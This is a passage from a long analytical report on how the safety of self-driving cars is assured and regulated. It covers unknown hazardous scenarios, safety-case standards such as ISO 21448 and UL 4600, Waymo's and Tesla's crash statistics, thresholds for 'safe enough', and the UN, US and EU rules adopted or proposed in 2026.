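After a million kilometres, the developer has found about 95 of the 1,000 scenarios. Even if engineers fix all 95 perfectly, more than 90% of the original risk remains. If the same total risk came from one scenario that occurred every 10,000 kilometres, the car would have encountered it about 100 times during the test.

A developer can still estimate the risk from scenarios that are missing from the list. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the number of scenarios that occurred exactly once:

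rate of new hazardous scenarios ≈ N₁/D.

In the first case, the million kilometres would contain about 100 hazardous encounters, and about 90 of them would involve a scenario that occurred only once. The estimated rate of encounters with new scenarios is therefore about 90 per million kilometres, close to the true figure. A large number of one-off scenarios suggests that the search is far from finished. The method works only if the test driving resembles later driving and the developer notices each hazardous encounter. Engineers also have to decide when two closures count as the same scenario, which gives them some control over the estimate.

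Customers' cars could supply far more kilometres of driving data than test fleets. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to compress each drive into a sequence of actions, such as braking or changing lanes, with a short equation for each movement. They want to estimate how often each combination occurs in real traffic. The project focuses on how road users move, so it would need additional data on temporary cones, and the researchers had not yet decided how to represent the correlations between conditions.

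*Positive Trust Balance* treats both improvement before release and monitoring afterwards as essential. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that ISO 21448 is useless because some scenarios are unknown, but some of those scenarios will first appear when the car is already carrying passengers, and monitoring can only reduce how often they recur.

### Complete data and pass marks

A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to specify what the training and test data should contain, but there is no agreed measure of when the data is complete. Suppose a team lists five types of cone, four kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather, six spacings and five road layouts. Covering every combination would take at least 5 · 4 · 4 · 6 · 5 = 2,400 images, while covering every pair of values may take only a few dozen. The team could call either dataset complete, but neither would include the patrol cars,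 which aren't on the list.

Work on common measures has only just begun. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a technical report that ISO's working group on AI started on 2 June 2026. The group started a second report the same day, which DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* describes only by its title. Until shared measures exist, an assessor can check whether the team gave reasons for its list and whether failures on the road fall outside it.

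Numerical pass marks are also rare. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk. ISO considers it "not possible" to give detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk from AI, because its uses vary so much and the technology changes quickly. ISO 21448 requires developers to set acceptance criteria but lets them choose the numbers. Two companies could therefore follow the same standards and accept very different rates of vehicles entering closed lanes.

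Even the meaning of a chosen number can be unclear. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that ISO 21448 allows two readings of "hazardous event." For the robotaxi, a team would have to decide whether to count every entry into a closed lane or only those that could have hurt someone. If workers were present in one closure out of five, the second count could be a fifth of the first.

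These standards set no fixed numerical limits, but they can still be useful. ISO 26262 has no failure-rate target for software either, and a single limit for all detectors would make little sense because the harm from a missed cone depends on the vehicle's speed, its other sensors and its planner. A company that writes down "one in 100,000" before testing has at least made a commitment that others can check. That benefit is lost if the company can change the number after seeing the results, so an assessor needs the date of and reason for every change.

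### Arguments written to persuade

Koopman and Widen observe that UL 4600 lets the creator of a safety case define what "safe" means. That person usually works for the company that wants to sell the vehicle. The company could define "safe" narrowly and collect strong evidence for only that narrow claim. For instance, a claim about "construction zones" might not cover a lane that police have closed after a crash.

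Honest engineers can make the same mistake, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls this a natural concern with safety cases. It proposes that developers systematically search for defeaters (doubts that would undermine a claim) and document how they resolved each one. For the cones, one defeater might be that every cone in the tests stood upright. The team could resolve it by testing with fallen cones or by narrowing the claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies this method to self-driving cars. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends it for general-purpose AI, where developers also have an incentive to demonstrate safety rather than assess it impartially.

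*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that searching for defeaters, the reasons a safety argument might not hold, takes a lot of labour and depends on the judgement of analysts, who can share the same biases. The paper therefore classifies defeaters from real safety cases, so that analysts don't have to rely on their imagination alone. The classification helps most with the kinds of mistake that others have already made.

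An independent assessor has less incentive than the company to believe the company's argument. UL Standards & Engagement says conformance to UL 4600 involves both self-assessment and independent assessment. *Assurance 2.0* calls competent external reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but warns that they are typically involved only occasionally, mostly towards the end. By then the company may have built its cars around a 150-metre detector, and making up the missing 50 metres would be expensive. Because UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, a reviewer can also find the argument complete and well supported without establishing that one entry in 100,000 is acceptable.

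Indicators tied to claims give outsiders a more direct check. If the claim in the safety case is at most one entry per 100,000 closures, and the fleet makes three entries in its first 10,000, the claim fails however well the safety case is written. Outsiders can see this only if they have both the number of entries and the number of closures the cars passed.

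## What "safe enough" means and what crash statistics can show

UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company that follows it still has to choose one. The debate is mainly about four thresholds, and a fleet can meet one of them and fail the others: fewer crashes than average drivers, driving that matches a careful and competent driver's, absence of unreasonable risk, and no group made worse off.

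### Four thresholds and one fleet

Engineers say a fleet has a "positive risk balance" if it causes no more harm per mile than the average human driver in comparable conditions. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so this is a modest target for software, which has none of these impairments.

The careful and competent driver is a higher standard, and it applies to conduct in each situation, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Waymo uses a version of this standard to test collision avoidance, comparing its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo can't turn that model into a crash-rate benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

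The absence of unreasonable risk is the aim of ISO 26262 and the top-level goal of Waymo's safety case. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman says that in practice this means the vehicle has no unresolved defect of the kind that would lead to a recall. Koopman is an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600. He points out that a fleet could meet this threshold and still make the roads more dangerous. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, crashes would probably rise, but investigators might find no specific defect that would justify a recall.

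The last threshold rules out moving risk from one group to another. Koopman imagines robotaxis that eliminate rider deaths but triple the danger to pedestrians. Total deaths could fall while people too poor to ride in them faced a much higher risk.

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 40 people a year. A robotaxi fleet replaces them all and kills 20 a year, but its cars repeatedly drive past stopped school buses.

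| Threshold | Result for this fleet |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than average drivers | Meets it, with 20 deaths instead of 40 |
| Careful and competent driver | Fails, because such a driver stops for a bus with its stop arm out |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Fails once the pattern is known, because the company could identify and correct a specific defect |
| No group made worse off | Depends on how often human drivers pass stopped buses |

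Suppose robotaxis illegally pass one stopped school bus in 1,000. If human drivers pass one in 200, children are probably safer with the robotaxis, but if human drivers pass only one in 5,000, the robotaxis do it five times as often. Human drivers do pass stopped buses. In Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same bus that a Waymo car passed.

Koopman's own thought experiment is more extreme. Self-driving cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen. He uses it to show that a falling total isn't enough for public acceptance, and he proposes treating the thresholds as separate constraints. With r_i for the different kinds of risk, a company that minimises the weighted sum

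w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

can offset a rise in one risk with a fall in another. Under Koopman's rule, the fleet must instead satisfy

r_i ≤ t_i for every i,

where t_i is the limit for that risk. His list also includes obeying road rules unless there is a good reason not to.

This handles the school-bus fleet better than a single average does, but someone still has to choose the groups and the limits. Checking more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst checks 20 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, on average one will appear worse off even if none is.

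### How many miles a fatality rate takes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. The human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The bound for a record without events, used earlier for school buses, gives

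n ≈ 3/p = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

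Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In March, it reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July. This growth has made some older estimates out of date. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that the company would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers, but he based this on 50,000 rides a week, or roughly 250,000 miles.

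Driving 275 million miles passes the RAND test only if nobody dies. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Waymo may have had no chance to avoid him, but the human fatality rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must count this one. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

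The test is also hard to pass for a fleet that is safer than human drivers. If the fleet's true fatality rate is half the human rate, it can expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none is only 22%. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman estimates that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone knows how fatalities will turn out. Human drivers would cause about 10.9 deaths over that distance, and a fleet would have to cause no more than five to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. A fleet with half the human fatality rate would stay within that limit only about 54% of the time.

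Waymo agrees that it can't yet show a statistically significant result for deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries, which are much more common.

### Waymo's comparison

*Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, September 2026) reports Waymo's latest figures, which cover the 271.3 million miles through the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

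| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The estimated 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of roughly 85% to 99%, and even the low end is a very large reduction.

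The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. These make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and are the type that needless braking would cause. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which other drivers hit stationary robotaxis.

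Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways because its own freeway mileage is still small. The comparison therefore can't show whether its cars are safe around closed freeway lanes, the issue in California's November order.

Streets within a county also differ in danger, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive:

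benchmark = Σ s_k · h_k,

where s_k is the share of Waymo's miles in area k and h_k the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should face a benchmark of 4.8, and with 3 crashes per million miles it would look worse than human drivers without the weighting and better with it.

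People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The injury figure therefore already accounts for unreported human crashes, which Carscoops suggests make robotaxis probably even safer than the figures indicate. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

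Mixing units can also distort such comparisons. US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so Waymo correctly compares its rate with the crashed-vehicle rate.

Some differences remain. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, its cars are newer than average, and none of its cities gets much snow. Its own staff did the analysis, although they published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The company also publishes its mileage by area and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can check the work.

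### Studies from outside the company

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would have done so in only 22% of 736 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

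The self-driving vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rates were about equal.

Estimates of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, based on a human rate of 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use a rate of 1.27, which is lower because they include Oakland and other surrounding areas, don't weight streets by Waymo's routes and don't correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would still be about half that. The city's results support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury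 crashes than human drivers, but not a precise percentage.

The IIHS study isn't fully independent because it had to use Waymo's mileage and the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. The judgement about calling the police was also subjective. The study found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That helps explain the low injury rate, but not the lower overall crash rate. The study counted three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected for human drivers, but the interval is wide enough to include anything from a large improvement to a large deterioration. Waymo's later data, with over five times the mileage, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

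Insurance claims are another measure, since they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains little of the gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo, and several of its authors were Waymo staff.

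The choice of benchmark can still change the result. A report by the group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but significantly more crashes with a serious injury or death. Andrew Miller, who writes about transport policy, rejects the finding. Professional drivers are a sensible comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

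### Tesla's figures

None of these results applies to Tesla. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. This method can't measure how often the cars crash, since a fleet could have the same mix as human drivers and crash ten times as often.

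For its driver assistance, Tesla has long advertised the average distance between crashes and set it beside a national average. Drivers tend to use such features more on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Suppose every car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2.5 elsewhere, whether or not driver assistance is on. If 90% of assisted miles are on highways, compared with 30% of other miles, the rates are

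0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 2.5 = 0.7 and 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 2.5 = 1.9.

A feature with no effect would appear to prevent 63% of crashes. Analyzing highways and other roads separately would remove this error, but Tesla's cars are also newer than the average car, and their owners may drive differently.

Tesla's crash statistics measure Full Self-Driving and the supervising driver together, so no adjustment can reveal how the software would perform alone. If the software starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, the trip counts as safe. This matters because Tesla plans to remove supervision. Tesla's records also have gaps, and the company told NHTSA that it couldn't consistently identify crashes in poor visibility. Waymo's figures deserve much more weight than Tesla's because outsiders can trace them to individual crashes and known mileage.

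### Do good results make process standards unnecessary?

If a fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, it may seem pointless to require documents about how the company labelled its images or reviewed its code. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* says critics who cite cars driving into floodwater or through a police standoff should compare how often robotaxis do something dangerous that a person wouldn't with how often they avoid a mistake that a person would make. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association similarly complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. Process standards are also an indirect measure of safety, since a company can complete all the paperwork for a bad detector.

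Koopman replies that averages hide repeated failures. The 12 citations behind Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 involved no collision, so they added nothing to the company's crash rate. If one illegal pass in 5,000 ends with a car hitting a child, there would be a more than 99% chance that no child was hit in the 23 incidents that the Austin school district documented by January 2026. A fleet that made 2,300 such passes would have a 37% chance of hitting at least one child. A traffic citation reveals the danger at once, before the fleet has grown enough for it to appear in crash statistics.

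Another objection is that existing evidence becomes less relevant with every software update. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo pools data from different software releases to get enough of it. If a new release were as dangerous as an average human driver and drove 4 million miles in a week, it would cause about one serious crash. Waymo's overall reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to 93%, so readers of the total would not notice that the new release had no safety benefit.

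Severe crashes are also too rare to guide early decisions. A new company has no driverless record when it first removes the human driver, and Waymo's record can't substitute for one. Any evidence at that point has to come from testing, analysis and the way the company develops its software.

Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough through its internal safety framework and safety case, and uses crash data afterwards to check those decisions. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its process has worked so far on city streets, but it doesn't show that another company could do without such a process.

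The strongest argument against delay is that it would harm people. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin that supports the case for treating the technology as a public health breakthrough. Waymo estimated in March 2026 that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. By that estimate, grounding the fleet for six months would lead to about 23 more serious-injury crashes.

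The estimate assumes that the robotaxis replace average human driving, rather than replacing bus trips or adding trips that people would otherwise skip. Koopman warns that cheap robotaxis could increase traffic. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents the statistical case alongside a medical analogy, in which a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse a death in its trial by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. He finds both arguments compelling. The analogy is a weaker objection to Waymo now than it would have been after a million miles, because Waymo's cars have a long record to compare with human drivers, but it still applies to companies without such a record.

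Koopman accepts part of the argument about delay. Once a fleet is no worse than human drivers on average, he wouldn't hold it back to improve that average further. He would still require it to meet the other constraints, and how many more serious crashes result depends on how much driving has to stop in the meantime. If Waymo had kept its cars away from school bus routes at pick-up times, and this had removed 5% of its mileage for six months, its own estimate implies about one additional serious crash, compared with the 23 from grounding the fleet.

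## The case for making safety standards binding

A company can accept every limit Koopman proposes and still be the only one checking whether its cars stay within them. In the United States, no federal rule requires an outsider to review a safety case before a self-driving car carries passengers, and following ISO 26262 or UL 4600 is voluntary. Regulators in many other countries want to see such evidence before a car is released and to have the power to block the release.

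### The regulators' argument

Their argument has four premises:

1. An authority can't find out how a learned component will behave by inspecting it.
2. A system can pass a fixed test and still fail in situations that the test leaves out.
3. Recalls come only after the public has faced the danger.
4. A standard gives auditors something definite to check.

They conclude that the law should make companies work to a recognised standard and show their evidence to an outside reviewer before release.

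According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from the Russian Federation in a UN working party on automated vehicles thought it impossible to verify the performance of AI systems and suggested dealing with the risk in an audit of the manufacturer. "Impossible" is too strong, since anyone with representative data can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians. But a driving test works less well for a network than for a person. Authorities can license human drivers without inspecting their brains because people are alike in relevant ways, so an examiner can learn a lot from a short drive. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat, and nothing guarantees this for a network. An authority can't work out from the weights, or from an afternoon on a test track, how the car will respond to a road closure that nobody has tried, so it depends on the developer's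 evidence.

Fixed tests could mislead regulators even before machine learning. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test, a deception exposed in 2015. A learned planner can similarly do better in a test than on the road, even if nobody intends to cheat. If a published test has a child-sized dummy run out from behind a van, developers will collect thousands of examples of that scene to train the planner.

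A regulator could instead keep its tests secret and draw them at random. A system that fails in one scenario in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 secret tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. A system that fails in one in 10,000 would pass all 300 about 97% of the time, even though a large fleet would regularly produce such failures. Secret tests can therefore identify a poor system, but passing them doesn't show that a system is good enough. IRT SystemX (2020), in a French contribution to the UN's work on validation, proposed combining tests with an audit. The audit would cover the manufacturer's safety rules, its validation methods and how it manages driving scenarios. The tests would measure performance on closed sites and public roads, using both standard scenarios and ones specific to the vehicle's use.

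Software updates have made recalls fast, as companies can point out, but speed matters less when a fleet is large. Waymo finished its correction eight weeks after the first known illegal school-bus pass. Suppose a weakness leads to one dangerous event per million miles. A fleet that drives 50,000 miles a week will have such an event about every 20 weeks, while one that drives 4 million miles a week will have about 32 in eight weeks. Some cases also take much longer. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian in sun glare in November 2023, and NHTSA was still investigating three years later. Review before release will also miss some problems, especially ones nobody has imagined, but to be useful it only has to catch some of them before they show up on the road.

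The premise about auditors is the weakest. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that the main standards give useful guidance but are still hard to apply consistently to complex, data-driven systems. If two auditors would reach different verdicts on the same detector, a binding standard gives legal force to one auditor's opinion. An auditor can still check a company against its own commitments, for instance by comparing its labelling instructions with the range its detector must reach. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes a method for such checks that starts from individual claims and examines how well the evidence supports each one. This kind of review can find bad reasoning but can't establish that the car is safe.

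The argument is good support for an outside review of the developer's evidence, but weaker support for a legal duty to follow one particular standard.

### Four ways to give a standard force

Lawmakers can cite a standard in a law, so that breaking the standard breaks the law. US vehicle safety standards cite many SAE test procedures this way. Companies then know exactly what they have to do, but an engineer with a better method can't use it until the law changes. This approach works poorly for learned components. If a law cited the software part of ISO 26262 in full, companies would have to measure how many lines of a network's code their tests had run, from which they would learn almost nothing about the network.

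Another approach treats compliance as evidence. Under much of EU product law, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The manufacturer may use a different method if it can show that the product still meets the requirement. Few small companies will pay for that, so they tend to follow the standard even though it is optional.

A law can also require a safety case without naming any standard, as the UN rules do. A developer could then base its argument on ISO 21448, UL 4600 or its own methods. The UN guidance may still name standards. One proposal for it, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists China's national standards for functional safety and for safety of the intended functionality as "references for implementation". The guidance creates no new obligations, but a company that ignores the listed documents can expect to be asked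 why it did so.

The lightest option is to leave standards voluntary and let courts consider them. An injured person can present a departure from common practice as evidence of carelessness, and the company can point to its compliance, though that doesn't rule out liability. In the United States, even a manufacturer that meets a binding federal vehicle standard can still be liable under common law. The main drawback is that a court gets involved only after a crash, and only if the parties don't settle.

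Lawmakers also have to choose how specific the law should be. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) want enough legal certainty for developers without overregulation that would disadvantage them against other markets. They describe two approaches, one using concrete metrics and checklists, the other using concise definitions of "safety" and "risk". A checklist is easier to follow, but it is also easier for an unsafe car to pass. Clear definitions leave more to judgement, which is an improvement only if the people judging are competent.

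### The UN rules of 24 June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which share most of their technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both cover systems from SAE Level 3 upwards and exclude driver assistance. Neither would therefore apply to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the subject of two of NHTSA's largest investigations.

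An ADS has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and free of unreasonable risk. Even the specific duties are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one from the draft GTR, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

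Each manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers development, production, deployment and the years afterwards, with periodic internal and external audits. This part of the review assesses the company rather than the car. Under the draft guidance, the authority checks that the company has a safety policy and a clear governance structure, and that it recognises the risks of its ADS work throughout the life cycle. It also considers whether the people who make safety decisions are suitably qualified and experienced. If a developer often retrains its networks, an auditor might usefully ask who can stop a release and on what evidence.

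The manufacturer then writes a safety case for each ADS feature. A proposal by the European Commission, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists four criteria for judging whether the evidence covers enough: the operating environment, the behaviours the car needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of them is sufficient alone. For example, a test plan organised only by type of street might include every road around a school but omit the state law on when oncoming traffic must stop for a school bus.

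Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The simulations must be credible, and an amendment prepared for the June vote would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A reviewer could then see which claims the simulation results don't support.

Authorities can also run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance allows these to be virtual, and to take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the domain are useful because a car has to detect when it has left the conditions it can handle. Under another proposal, from SAE, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision during its road tests or the confirmatory tests and, if the ADS contributed, show how the final version deals with it.

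The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after release. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report to the authorities: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles also need a data recorder. The June amendment requires images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The Uber car in Tempe first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so such a recording would include the whole sequence. Investigators would also need the object list and the planned path to tell a perception failure from a planning failure.

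### What the rules ask of learned components

The UN texts don't mandate a particular technology or set a numerical pass mark for a neural network or its training data. They cover learned components through the safety case, in which the manufacturer has to support any claim that depends on a trained component, such as a pedestrian detector. A good reviewer will ask where the training images came from and which pedestrians they lack, but a weak reviewer could accept a safety case that hardly mentions the data.

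When countries discussed firmer control of AI in 2022, France's expert stressed the importance of being able to check that such systems work properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the same discussion, OICA, the international carmakers' association, agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to the vehicle's type approval. This principle rules out cars that keep learning from their own driving and change such software without approval.

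A separate UN group is writing a reference document on managing AI risks in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its outline treats data as a "safety-relevant engineering artefact" and covers traceability, several sources of evidence and continuous monitoring. On 14 December 2026, the group will discuss whether to add human oversight and controllability. Until the group finishes the document, reviewers who want detailed expectations for training data will have to consult documents such as ISO/PAS 8800.

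In May 2026 the drafters listed other gaps, including remote assistance, which the first versions don't address. In Austin, a remote agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. The drafters also listed the provisions on safety cases and monitoring as needing amendment or improvement. The next phase opens in The Hague on 7 December, and the group expects to finish final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA rightly called the rules the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

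### What each text obliges countries to do

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| International agreement | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | Template for national rules |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |
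| Approval in one country | Valid in the others that apply it | No automatic effect elsewhere |

Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, so as of early December, no manufacturer can obtain an approval under it. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. However, a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties disagree. If there were 60 parties, for example, 13 would have to object to block it. Even after adoption, it doesn't bind a country that has notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply it.

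The GTR requires less of governments. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start its national process for adopting some or all of the text, and notify the forum in writing if it finds it can't. Countries may also set stricter rules. A government can therefore support the GTR in Geneva without changing its own law, as Sidley expects the United States to do.

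Mutual recognition makes the UN Regulation valuable to manufacturers. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that they have worried that a car developed for one market could be barred from another. Mutual recognition also means that passengers in one country may depend on a review done in another. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the provisions on authorities' competencies also applied to authorities that only accept a foreign approval. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. If one authority reviews safety cases less strictly than the rest, manufacturers have a reason to apply there.

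### The United States

American federal law already sets binding vehicle standards, but they mostly cover equipment and crash protection. A car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet all of them whatever its driving software does. In *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked for comments on a framework for that software. James (2025) reports in *NHTSA proposes rules for US vehicles with automated driving systems* that there were still no federal regulations specific to self-driving cars in January 2025, when the agency issued another proposal.

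By July 2026, NHTSA had announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems (ADS). *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026) lists this work alongside several rulemakings to adapt existing standards, a shorter crash-reporting order and faster exemptions for vehicles that don't meet the standards. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

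A safety case fits awkwardly into this system. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, because a manufacturer that certifies its own cars has to know whether they comply. A manufacturer can't determine this from a standard like "as safe as a competent and careful driver". Consumer Reports therefore wants objective criteria for any such comparison, and wants NHTSA or outside experts to assess safety claims independently. Without these, it warns, the manufacturer alone would decide whether a car is safe enough.

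States have filled part of the gap. California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 because it requires permits. Federal preemption could remove such powers before NHTSA has comparable ones, which Consumer Reports opposes. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 adults, 52% wanted local government to keep the power to decide whether and how self-driving cars operate in their communities, and 21% did not.

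### The European Union and its AI Act

The March 2026 version of the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its introduction calls for a safety management system, fixed parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging simulation results, and reports on vehicles in use. The EU's rules for automated driving systems therefore already resembled the UN rules before the forum voted, and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon after adoption.

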